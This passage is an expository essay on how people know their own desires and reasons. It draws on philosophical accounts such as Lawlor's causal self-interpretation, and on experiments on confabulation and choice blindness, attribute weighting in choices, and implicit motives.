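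A deeper problem, according to Jonathan Webber's *Knowing One's Own Desires* (2016), is that Katherine can't have learned all her desires by deliberating. When she asks whether a second child is desirable, she could be asking whether it would be good or whether it attracts her. Judgements about what is good often leave desires unchanged, as when a commuter decides that it would be better to cycle to work but still wants to drive. If Katherine is asking what attracts her, she has to weigh broken nights against company for her son according to how much she wants sleep and how much she wants him to have a sibling, so she must already know those desires.

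She can't safely infer her desires from her past behaviour either. Webber gives the example of Daniel, a character in Jean-Paul Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, who sets out to drown his cats in the Seine to prove that he isn't sentimental. Daniel has thought about how he treats the cats but misread it, and at the water's edge he finds he can't go through with the plan. Webber's remedy, taken from Sartre, resembles Ashwell's. Desires affect how things seem to us, so Daniel could have discovered his by noticing how the cats appealed to him.

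Moran is surely right that thinking changes some desires. Someone who wants to leave her job because she believes the work is better elsewhere will normally stop wanting to when she learns it isn't. Katherine may likewise settle part of what she wants by thinking about it. But Lawlor points out that she can also set aside whether a second child is affordable or wise and ask whether she wants one. She might find that she wants another child and still decide not to have one.

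Shuhei Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, argues that the accounts given by Moran, Byrne and Ashwell all fail, either because they can't adequately explain the authority with which people report their desires or because the methods they describe don't really involve looking outward. He still hopes to find a method of looking outward that works. Lawlor, by contrast, thinks that people in cases like Katherine's look inward.

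### Reading the signs

On Lawlor's account, Katherine treats her feelings, images and inner speech as effects and asks what is causing them. A desire for another child would explain her lingering over baby clothes, her envy and her words by the crib, so she infers that she has that desire. Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation. Katherine draws the inference from private evidence and doesn't need to ask whether her thoughts are reasonable. Lawlor claims only that this is one common way to know a desire, and she limits the claim to desires that nothing systematically prevents a person from noticing. Peter Carruthers goes further and thinks that people know almost all their attitudes by interpreting themselves.

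Lawlor suggests why a desire would leave such traces, though she describes her explanation as speculation. Attention is limited, and people tend to plan around whatever holds it, so a desire that produces gripping images is more likely to be fulfilled. She leaves open whether the desire causes the images or having them is part of having the desire.

Two signs suggest that Katherine has found the right answer. The desire she names should explain the thoughts she has been having, and naming it should change what she thinks and feels afterward. Her envy fades, she begins to feel hope or anticipation, and she asks "how might we?" instead of "do I want this?"

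Both signs can mislead her. In one version of the story, Katherine replays her daydreams and notices that the imagined child is always just like the son she has. She then finds herself wishing she could freeze him at his present age, and decides that she really wants "to have him all over again". Most of her earlier evidence fits this answer equally well, because a mother who misses her son's infancy would also linger over his old clothes and might envy a pregnant friend. More evidence of the same kind won't help, just as Omar could not learn from more pleasant evenings whether he wanted company or rest. She would do better to imagine something that would appeal to her only if she wants a second child, such as a baby quite unlike him, crying while her son demands his breakfast.

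Feeling certain would not show that Katherine knows what she wants. Lawlor observes that some people are so uncomfortable not knowing what they want that they cling to the first answer they find and try to live by it. Others never settle on an answer, because some more complicated desire could always explain the same thoughts. And if Katherine lets the years pass without deciding, she may come under pressure to say that she wanted another child "but not enough", which fits what she did whether or not it is true.

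The change in her thoughts afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems. Once a woman has told herself that she wants a baby, she may well start to plan and hope, even if she didn't want one before. Charles Taylor argued that people partly shape their emotions by putting them into words, and he thought that desires were closely connected to emotions. If so, Katherine could come to want a baby because she mistakenly concluded that she already did, much as Omar's pleasant evenings might have given him the wish for company that he inferred from them.

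Katherine also relies on common-sense ideas about the signs of desire, and these may be wrong. If her relatives keep asking when the next baby is due, their questions, rather than a desire, could put "have another" into her head. And if she described the words and images to her husband, he might interpret them as well as she could. Lawlor's argument can't rule this out, because she invented Katherine to show how people search for their desires, and an invented case can't show how often they succeed.

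Under the test Marcus proposes for desires connected with pleasure, you know what you want if getting it brings the pleasure you expected. The test works well for choosing from a menu, but Katherine would learn the result only after the child was born.

### Wanting a drink and wanting a child

Most desires are much easier to identify. In *What Do You Really Want?*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, Quassim Cassam imagines that a waiter asks what you would like to drink. You know that you want a gin and tonic, and you would be irritated if your companion asked how you knew. Cassam calls this mundane self-knowledge, elsewhere called trivial self-knowledge. He contrasts it with substantial self-knowledge, the kind Katherine is seeking, which concerns a person's character, values, complex emotions and fundamental desires.

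Cassam thinks the difference is one of degree, and that people use inference in both cases. In Proust's novel, Marcel believes that he no longer loves Albertine until he hears that she has left. He can infer from his anguish that he still loves her, provided he understands what is causing it. At the restaurant, you might imagine the taste of the gin or remember enjoying one last night, notice how this makes you feel, and infer that you want one. The inference is so quick that you are barely aware of it. Cassam doesn't think you could find out what you want by considering what you ought to want. If your doctor has told you to drink less, you have a good reason not to want the gin, but you can still want it.

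Cassam thinks you infer even the desire for a drink, and his evidence is that you can be wrong about it. The drink may arrive and turn out not to be what you really wanted. But you may have wanted it and been wrong only about whether you would enjoy it. Lawlor is more cautious and finds it plausible that people know some very simple desires, such as the desire for a headache to stop, just by having them. But she suspects that people who seem to know at once that they want to go for a run have sometimes inferred it without noticing.

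Byrne's rule explains how you know you want a drink at least as well as Cassam's inference does. A gin and tonic sounds delicious, there is little else to consider, and you conclude that you want one. Even the patient with the strict doctor can follow the rule if being delicious is enough to make a drink desirable. The rule is least helpful to someone like Katherine, who may be sure that a second child would be a good thing and still not know whether she wants one. Moran's account suits desires that respond to reasons, such as wanting a new job, and he doesn't apply it to hunger, which he thinks can simply come over a person.

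Ashwell's proposal can cover both the drink and the child, since either can look attractive. But a second child may look attractive to Katherine when she pictures a newborn asleep in her arms and unattractive when she pictures the sleepless nights. To learn from these appearances what she wants, she has to work out which come from a desire for a child and which from missing her son's infancy or dreading those nights. She is then interpreting herself in the way Lawlor describes.

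## Explaining a choice: identical stockings and swapped photographs

Katherine had to guess which of her thoughts came from a wish for a child, and nobody could tell her whether she had guessed right. An experimenter can sometimes check this kind of guess by arranging the cause of a choice herself, asking people why they chose, and comparing their answers with what she did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered many such comparisons in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and added several of their own.

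### Four identical pairs of stockings

In one of their studies, an interviewer in a shop pretended to run a consumer survey. He showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when he asked them to explain their choice. When he asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misheard him or were "dealing with a madman".

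Nisbett and Wilson think these shoppers were judging what would be a plausible reason for liking stockings, such as the knit, weave or sheerness rather than their place on the table. The experimenters found the effect of position by accident, while trying without success to influence people by changing the smell of the garments. They could only guess at the cause, which may be that shoppers are used to looking around before they choose and so pass over whatever they see first.

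If that guess is right, the shoppers may have explained their choices correctly. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in their 2014 review *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argue that position may not have been a reason anyone could have reported. Suppose a shopper looks from left to right and switches to each new pair if it seems at least as good as the best so far. Because the pairs are identical, she switches each time and ends up with the fourth. Position affected her choice only by fixing the order in which she looked. She is therefore right to say that she compared quality and didn't care where the stockings lay.

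*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, draws a similar distinction. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is what a person would introspect.

Whether the shopper is right therefore depends on what the interviewer wants to know. "Quality" may correctly describe what she was judging, but it can't explain why she chose this pair over the other three, because the pairs did not differ in quality. If she says the fourth pair is sheerer, she is wrong about the stockings, though she may still have chosen that pair because it looked sheerer to her. The interviewer didn't ask people how they had compared the pairs, so nobody knows how many followed a rule like hers. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

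### Judging a job applicant

The study by Nisbett and Bellows is harder to explain away, because it compared people's explanations with the guesses of observers. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader was told she would meet her. Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file answered similar questions from one-line descriptions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

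By comparing the different versions, the experimenters could calculate how much each fact had really changed the average rating. These are the correlations they found:

| Rating | Readers' explanations and actual effects | Readers' explanations and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers explained their ratings of intelligence very accurately, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated with the actual effects at 0.98. Most people know that good academic credentials make a person seem intelligent. Fewer know that we tend to rate someone more favourably if we expect to meet her, and on the other three ratings the readers and observers made similar mistakes. As with Ruth and her colleague, even the accurate explanations gave no sign of privileged access.

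These correlations compare averages across only five facts, and averages can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like him less, and each reader correctly reported its effect on her. The average effect would be zero. An observer who guessed that coffee makes no difference would be exactly right about the average, even though each reader knew something about herself that he didn't. Critics who reanalysed the data reported clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. In 2025, Morris and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating separately for each person how much each feature of an option influenced their choices.

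### Knowing the preference but not the process

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is narrower than people often assume. They deny that people have much direct access to the mental processes behind a preference, but they don't deny that people know the preference itself. A shopper knows which stockings she prefers, what she is paying attention to and what she feels.

They illustrate the difference with a question about memory. If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, it comes to mind at once, and you can't say how you found it. One acquaintance insisted that he could, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But this was only a step on the way, and he had no idea how he had retrieved that name.

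They accept that explanations are sometimes right. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will correctly say that this is why he dislikes the stranger. They think he is right because the obvious explanation happens to be true. They also accept that people might do better if an experimenter trained them to introspect or interrupted them mid-decision.

Some of the evidence in their own paper suggests that they credited people with too much knowledge of their feelings and motives. In an experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, people who were afraid of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up when they saw a warning of an electric shock and stayed steady when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought they were just noise. Yet they reported no less fear of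 snakes than the others. Perhaps they didn't know that their fear had changed, or perhaps walking up to a snake is a more sensitive measure of fear than a questionnaire.

### The wrong photograph

In the stocking study, the experimenters could detect the effect of position only by counting many people's choices, so they could not show that any one shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this for individuals with a card trick.

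The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. He then turned the pictures face down, slid one across the table and asked her why she had chosen it. Each participant chose from fifteen pairs and had to explain six of her choices. For three of those six, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, and he gave her the picture of the woman she had turned down.

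The 120 participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including people who said afterwards that something had been wrong and could pick out a swapped picture brought the total to no more than 26 per cent. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they did no better with pairs that looked less alike. When the experimenters described the trick to those who had noticed nothing and asked if they would have spotted it, 84 per cent said yes.

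Most people explained a choice they had not made as fluently as their real choices. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in length, detail, emotion or certainty. Some of the reasons fitted only the substituted face. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might give dark hair as his reason. A few answers still fitted the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile while looking at a photograph of a different, solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

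The researchers also suggest that people may invent their reasons even when nobody has swapped the photographs, since explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs are so alike. This similarity is weak evidence, because a true explanation can sound like an invented one. The experiment does show that a confident, detailed explanation need not have anything to do with why the person made the choice.

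### Missing a swap and keeping quiet about one

A participant can miss a swap and still be aware of her preference. When she pointed to the first woman, she presumably did find that woman more attractive. A few seconds later, she was mistaken about which woman she had pointed to. If she then said that she liked the earrings in the photograph she was holding, she might really have liked them, but they weren't the reason for her choice.

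She may also have known more than she said. Newell and Shanks argue that a fair test of awareness should be reliable, ask about information that bears on the decision, come as soon as possible, and be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows. Many classic studies asked vague questions, or asked them late. Johansson and colleagues asked for reasons immediately, but they mostly relied on people to speak up if they noticed a swap. They did this deliberately, to imitate ordinary life, where people aren't on guard against such tricks. They had no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps at once if they had been looking for them.

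Some people may have noticed the swap and been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. But Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported anything. The researchers conclude that people detect the swap but hesitate to report it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

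Neither result shows that people were knowingly keeping quiet. A wider pupil means the brain registered something unexpected, but the person may have felt only brief surprise. Someone who trusts the experimenter may also conclude that her own memory is wrong. Still, if the brain registers the mismatch, it must have kept some trace of the original choice, which is more self-knowledge than the detection rates suggest.

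### Firmer preferences and lasting changes

Few people care which of two strangers is prettier, and the evidence is mixed on whether they notice more swaps when the choice matters to them. When Johansson's group let shoppers taste jams and smell teas and then secretly switched the samples, the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021), a brain-recording study, cites earlier work in which people rarely missed swaps involving familiar brands or political preferences. Yet when Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political questionnaire in 2018, the participants corrected only about half of the reversed answers. There is some evidence that people detect more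 swaps when they were more confident in the original decision.

Strandberg and colleagues also found that the trick changed people's opinions. When participants answered the same questions again a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers attributed to them. The shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for those answers. An experiment with posters suggests that explaining a preference can alter it even without a trick.

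The opposite mistake, rejecting what one wanted, can have a similar effect. In experiments reported in *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people sometimes got the face they wanted through what seemed to be the wrong movement. They rejected it with very high confidence, and their later preferences changed.

People who change their minds may not know that they have. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which high-school students discussed whether to bus children between schools for racial integration. A persuasive student, working for the experimenters, argued against whatever the rest of the group believed. Most of those who had supported busing ended up against it and, on average, remembered having been against it all along, even though the experimenters had warned that they would check the students' answers against a questionnaire filled in before the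 discussion.

So a person's false account of their own opinions can become true, just as Katherine might come to want a baby after wrongly concluding that she already wanted one.

### Seventeen minutes on a two-second choice

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues suspected that people explain their choices badly because nobody helps them remember. They repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students. After one of the three swaps, they left the photograph face down and interviewed the student about the choice before letting her turn it over.

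The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment when she first saw the pictures, to hear his voice again, and to say what she looked at first and what happened next. He never asked why she had chosen that face, and he was careful not to suggest answers. Whenever she began to justify herself or generalise, he brought her back to the moment of choosing. These interviews lasted between 17 and 45 minutes, which should have given the students time to forget the face.

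Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after a guided interview, compared with 16 of 48 when the experimenter simply asked for their reasons. Many spoke up only at the end, around the time the experimenters revealed the trick. Students objected as soon as they turned the photograph over in 8 of the 25 cases with the guided interview and 5 of the 48 without it. The interviewer also knew which photographs he had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but a transcript wouldn't show an encouraging tone of voice.

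Even so, the difference is large, and it suggests that people who miss a swap often still have the memory of their choice but haven't retrieved it. They can answer the question by looking at the photograph in front of them.

Detecting the swap doesn't establish that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable too. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that they must be, since they came from the same act of remembering. A student called Rodolphe took two seconds to choose and seventeen and a half minutes to describe it. He said he noticed the woman's black hair against her white skin, then her eyes, then her jaw, though he also called the choice "mostly a reflex". Remembering her face would be enough to expose the swap, but it wouldn't show that the contrast between her hair and skin decided his choice, or even that he looked at her features in that order. The experimenters suggest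 recording people's eye movements to check the order, which would be a good start.

### When invention takes over

Split-brain patients give the most striking invented explanations, like the man who laughed in response to an instruction his speaking hemisphere never received. In another experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. From a set of pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. Speaking from his left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow, he explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga calls the system that produces such explanations "the interpreter" and believes everyone has one.

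He may be right, but these were a small number of patients with severe epilepsy. After their surgery, the real reason for choosing the shovel couldn't reach the part of the brain that produces speech, whereas in most people it could. Their answers show what someone may say when that information is missing, but not how often it is missing in other people.

Rebouillat and colleagues studied this question in people with intact brains. Thirty volunteers watched a face and a spiral superimposed on a screen and chose which one to concentrate on. The two images pulsed in alternation, so a computer could use electrodes on the scalp to estimate which one a volunteer was attending to. After five seconds, the screen displayed the object the volunteer had supposedly chosen. The display matched the computer's estimate on three quarters of the trials and contradicted it on the rest, and the volunteers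 knew it might be wrong. They then reported which object they had chosen and how sure they were.

Their reports agreed with the computer's estimate 71 per cent of the time when the picture matched it and 57 per cent of the time when the picture contradicted it. After a matching picture, confident reports agreed with the estimate more often than unconfident ones (80 per cent against 58). After a contradicting picture, confident reports agreed less often than unconfident ones (46 per cent against 66). People were most confident in a false report when the brain signal for their original choice had been weak and unsteady.

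Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal and external evidence about a decision, and give more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the internal evidence is strong, they notice that the photograph is wrong. If it is moderate, they may accept the photograph but feel less sure. If it is weak, they accept the photograph and feel as certain as if they had remembered their choice.

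However, when the experimenters told people which object to watch, the computer identified the right one only about 78 per cent of the time. Suppose a woman was watching the face, but the computer wrongly decided she was watching the spiral, and the screen then "misled" her by showing the face. She would confidently and correctly say she was watching the face, and the experimenters would record a confident confabulation. If the computer was wrong equally often in the main task, and its mistakes were unrelated to how easily people were swayed, then about 18 of the 43 reports counted as false in every hundred misleading trials were actually true.

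On the same assumptions, people named the object they had really watched 82 per cent of the time when the picture showed that object and 68 per cent of the time when it showed the other one. So the picture influenced them, but some of the apparent overconfidence may come from people who were right. In practice trials, Rebouillat and colleagues found that the brain signal was no weaker when the computer was wrong. Computer errors are therefore less likely to explain the link between weak signals and false reports, but this finding doesn't show how many of the confident reports were false.

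Their conclusion fits the older experiments well. A shopper comparing four identical pairs of stockings has almost no internal evidence for preferring any of them, but she can easily find reasons by looking at the pair in her hand. Someone choosing between photographs of two strangers has a little more internal evidence, but an experimenter she trusts seems to be showing her the one she chose. People should invent fewer reasons when they have a strong preference and can remember forming it.

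But Rebouillat and colleagues asked people only what they had chosen, not why. Strong internal evidence may protect a person from mistakes about what they chose, but much less from mistakes about why they chose it. A man can be certain which of two women he found more attractive without knowing that he preferred her because she looks like his sister's best friend.

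## Reporting what mattered in choosing a home or a film

Unlike a shopper comparing four identical pairs of stockings, someone renting a home can compare features that differ, such as size, kitchens and traffic noise, and she may remember which of them decided her choice. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately people can report the weight of each attribute, meaning how much that feature counts in their choices.

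In the first study, 237 Americans each made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes. A table described the homes by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, whose values changed with each choice. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing, so that they would read the table. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". In a second study, each of 251 new participants saw a different set of homes. In a third, 235 people chose between real films, described by viewers' ratings of qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. They then had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked.

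### Working out weights from choices

To check these reports, the researchers needed to know how much each attribute had actually influenced the choices. Suppose Leila is choosing between two homes, each scored from 0 to 1 on size, kitchen and quiet. A simple model multiplies each score by the weight she gives that attribute, adds the results, and predicts that she will prefer the home with the higher total.

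In her first choice, the homes are equally quiet, but home A is 0.5 better on size and 0.5 worse on kitchen. She takes A, so size must count for more than the kitchen. In the second choice, A is 0.2 better on size and 0.6 worse on kitchen. She takes B, so the kitchen's weight must be more than a third of the weight for size. When A is 0.3 better on size and 0.6 worse on kitchen, she takes A, so the kitchen's weight must be less than half the weight for size. If we set the weight for size at 0.8, the kitchen's weight is between about 0.27 and 0.4. If differences in quiet never affect her later choices, the weight for quiet is close to zero.

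Real people are less consistent, so the researchers assumed that a person usually takes the home with the higher total, and more reliably when the gap is large. The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *d* is A's lead and *β* is the person's consistency. If Leila's weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0, A leads by 0.25 in the first choice, and with *β* = 4 she would take it 73 per cent of the time. If she weighted size and kitchen equally, she would take it half the time. Each time she takes A in such a choice, the odds on the first set of weights over the second rise by a factor of 0.73/0.5, or about 1.46, just as each pleasant evening changed Omar's odds. Ten such choices would raise the odds about 45-fold. A computer can compare many possible sets of weights this way and find the one that best fits all 100 choices.

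Leila might use a shortcut instead of adding everything up. She might always take the bigger home and ignore the other attributes, treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, or notice only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. People can combine some of these shortcuts, so there are six possible methods, including the full calculation. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's choices and found that only 40 per cent of people used the full calculation. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, and may have underestimated how well people knew their own priorities.

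The researchers also tested their procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they had set. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for at least 80 per cent of choosers.

### How accurate the reports were

Suppose Leila reports weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, while the weights fitted to her choices are 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The correlation is 0.89. She has the order right but overrates the kitchen. The correlation would be the same if she halved all three answers, so the researchers also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which is 0.17 for Leila. In their studies, weights could range from −1 to 1.

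| Choices | Average correlation | Correlation without people who used one attribute | Average gap | Reported the fully correct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 35% |
| Homes, new set for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, as did 15 per cent of those choosing films. They could score a perfect correlation just by naming that attribute, but the results were nearly as good without these people. People might also have scored well by knowing only which attributes they had ignored, but the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51 when the researchers dropped every attribute that a person claimed to have given almost no weight.

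The figure may be lower for films partly because real films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue too. That makes it harder to tell from a person's choices which of the two mattered to her.

People knew less about their method than about their weights. They identified it much more often than the one in six expected by chance, but more than half were wrong about at least one of the three shortcuts. The fitting procedure is also sometimes wrong, though probably not often enough to explain so many errors.

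Morris and colleagues also described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. But the scientists predicted, on average, that 36 per cent of people would report the correct method, which was almost exactly right.

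### Observers who saw every choice

To compare choosers with observers, Morris and colleagues paired each of 421 new participants with someone from the first home study or the film study. These observers saw the same 100 pairs of options, learned which option the chooser had taken each time, and answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Unlike the choosers, the observers were offered a bonus for accuracy.

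The observers' answers correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. Choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than observers to identify the correct method. An outsider can therefore learn a lot about someone's priorities by watching her choose, but the chooser knows more.

It is less clear how she knows. The choices alone were enough for the computer to work out the fitted weights, but the observers, who saw the same choices, couldn't do the calculation in their heads. The choosers had an easier way to know. Leila might have decided early on to take the bigger home unless its kitchen was awful, and then she would only need to remember that rule. She would know what had driven her choices, but perhaps only in Moran's way, by having made up her mind.

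Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is a plausible explanation. They accept that a chooser might instead rely on memories of similar choices or on a theory about herself, such as being the kind of person who would hate a small home. But these alternatives are less likely because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. A stronger test would be to give people new weights they couldn't have predicted and see whether their reports changed to match. Researchers have since used this design on language models.

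Some choosers were almost perfectly accurate, while others did worse than chance. The researchers tested whether accuracy was related to attention, reasoning ability, experience, or people's ratings of their own self-reflection and insight. None of these predicted accuracy after correcting for the number of comparisons, so feeling that you know your own mind may be a poor guide to whether you do. However, a correlation across nine attributes is a rough measure of one person's accuracy, so the tests could have missed a modest relationship.

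### A favourable setting

The experiment made self-knowledge easier than it often is. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would ask about it later. Someone who does this may adopt a simple rule that is easy to remember. People also reported how they had chosen soon after the last choice, before they had much time to forget.

The table helped too, because it listed the attributes and people only had to say how much each had counted. The stocking shoppers had to think of the influences themselves, and position didn't occur to them. Morris and colleagues also excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. This was a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it left the study with little chance of detecting a position effect like the one in the stocking experiment.

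The weights describe how people choose between rows of ratings, and people may choose real homes differently. Leila might give the kitchen little weight when comparing flats in a table, then take a flat because she loved its kitchen. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that attributes may influence people less consciously when nobody lists them.

The study is good evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism about self-knowledge in cases where people knowingly compare features. It doesn't test whether people know what made those features matter to them, such as a childhood in a shared bedroom.

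### Parents choosing schools

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), published a year earlier, had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate, test results and average parent rating. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

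Across four studies, the average correlation between these percentages and the weights inferred from people's choices ranged from 0.45 to 0.54. When participants rated importance from 1 to 9 instead, the averages were only 0.34 to 0.40. Parents of teenagers did no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents. Some participants also saw an overall grade for each school from an invented ratings website. This grade accounted for 12 to 17 per cent of the total weight inferred from their choices, but they reported giving it only 6 to 12 per cent.

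Cash and Oppenheimer note that earlier comparisons of methods for measuring weights typically found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70, though most of those studies weren't designed to test self-knowledge. Cash and Oppenheimer's own results fall within or just below that range, while those of the home studies are well above it.

Part of the difference comes from measurement error, because fourteen choices are too few to estimate seven weights very precisely. To gauge this effect, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated choosers who applied the participants' reported weights perfectly. Even these choosers achieved average correlations of only 0.69 to 0.79, so the real participants were closer to perfect self-knowledge than the raw figures suggest.

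The two studies also calculated different kinds of correlation. Morris and colleagues calculated one within each person, which shows whether Leila knows that size matters more to her than the kitchen. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one across people for each attribute, which shows whether those who say that graduation rates matter a lot to them really give graduation rates more weight than other people do. People can know their own priorities well without knowing how those priorities compare with other people's. If size mattered most to almost everyone, and everyone knew it, the correlations within people could be high while the small differences between people remained hard to predict.

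The reported and inferred weights favoured different schools in 16 to 21 per cent of the choices. Cash and Oppenheimer see this as a serious problem for policies that rely on parents to know what they want from a school. The disagreement could also be seen as small, since the two sets of weights favoured the same school about four times in five, while random picks from three schools would agree only one time in three.

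### When friends know better

The observers in the home and film studies were strangers who saw only a record of choices. A friend may have years of evidence and notice things that a person would rather overlook. The psychologist Simine Vazire has compared what people know about themselves with what their friends know about them, though she studied behaviour and personality rather than desires.

In Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, 79 students wore a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes over four days. The students and their friends, parents and partners rated how much the students did each of 20 things compared with the average person. Each set of ratings correlated with the recordings at an average of 0.26. The students were better judges of how much they argued (0.28 against −0.05), and the others were better judges of how often the students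 attended class (0.33 against 0.07) and talked to someone one-on-one.

Combining the two sets of ratings raised the average correlation to 0.33. Some of this gain is automatic, since two predictors always fit a small sample at least as well as one. But for several behaviours, each set of ratings clearly added something, as Ruth's and her colleague's would if the two agreed only loosely. Yet when Vazire and Mehl asked 61 other people to guess who would be more accurate, they favoured the self for 24 of the 25 behaviours, all except laughing.

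Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, then asked which traits people judge best in themselves and which traits others judge best in them. She had 165 people rate themselves, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. The participants also took an intelligence test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders watched the speeches for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

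People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends did, as Vazire explains in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010). Their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, and both groups did equally well on talkativeness and assertiveness. Vazire's explanation is that other people can't easily see feelings, while people find it hard to judge themselves on traits they badly want to have. She adds in Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) that admitting a friend isn't brilliant is less threatening than admitting it about oneself. Friends rated participants more favourably than the participants rated themselves, but they were better at telling who was more intelligent than whom.

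If the same pattern holds for desires, people should be good at reporting a wish for a large kitchen, which is private and embarrasses nobody. Ruth's wish to be indispensable is also private, but she may not like to think she has it, and her friend could recognise it before she does.

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) gives this idea some support. In five experiments with 2,191 participants, researchers compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with what they chose. The reports correlated strongly with the choices, were more accurate than observers' guesses, and changed accordingly when the experimenters altered people's preferences. But people whose motives differed from their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to benefit others. They may have been deceiving themselves, or they may have knowingly misreported to make a good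 impression.

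## Motives measured by picture stories and motives people report

When people choose between homes listed in a table, they compare the options deliberately, and their reports match their choices fairly well. The psychologists David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (1989) that people also have another set of motives, which shows less in deliberate choices than in what they keep doing without being asked to choose.

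They studied three motives. People with a strong achievement motive enjoy mastering difficult things, those with a strong affiliation motive enjoy close and friendly relationships, and those with a strong power motive enjoy having an impact on other people. They proposed that each motive comes in two forms. An implicit motive is a disposition to find a kind of experience rewarding, which a child begins to acquire before she can talk. A self-attributed motive is a person's own view of what she values, which she learns later, in words, and partly from what other people expect of her. The two forms develop separately, so a man could sincerely say he has no interest in influence and still enjoy exerting it.

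Psychologists measure self-attributed motives with questionnaire items such as "I enjoy difficult work" and infer implicit motives from stories people make up about pictures. McClelland and his colleagues wanted a measure that behaved like hunger, which drives an animal and helps it learn a maze. Unlike the achievement motive inferred from their stories, people's stated desire for achievement did not help them learn, so the researchers concluded that stated desires do not work like motives.

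McClelland's group thought that people could discover their implicit motives through rigorous self-examination, as Thrash and Elliot (2002) point out in *Implicit and Self-Attributed Achievement Motives*.

### Scoring a story

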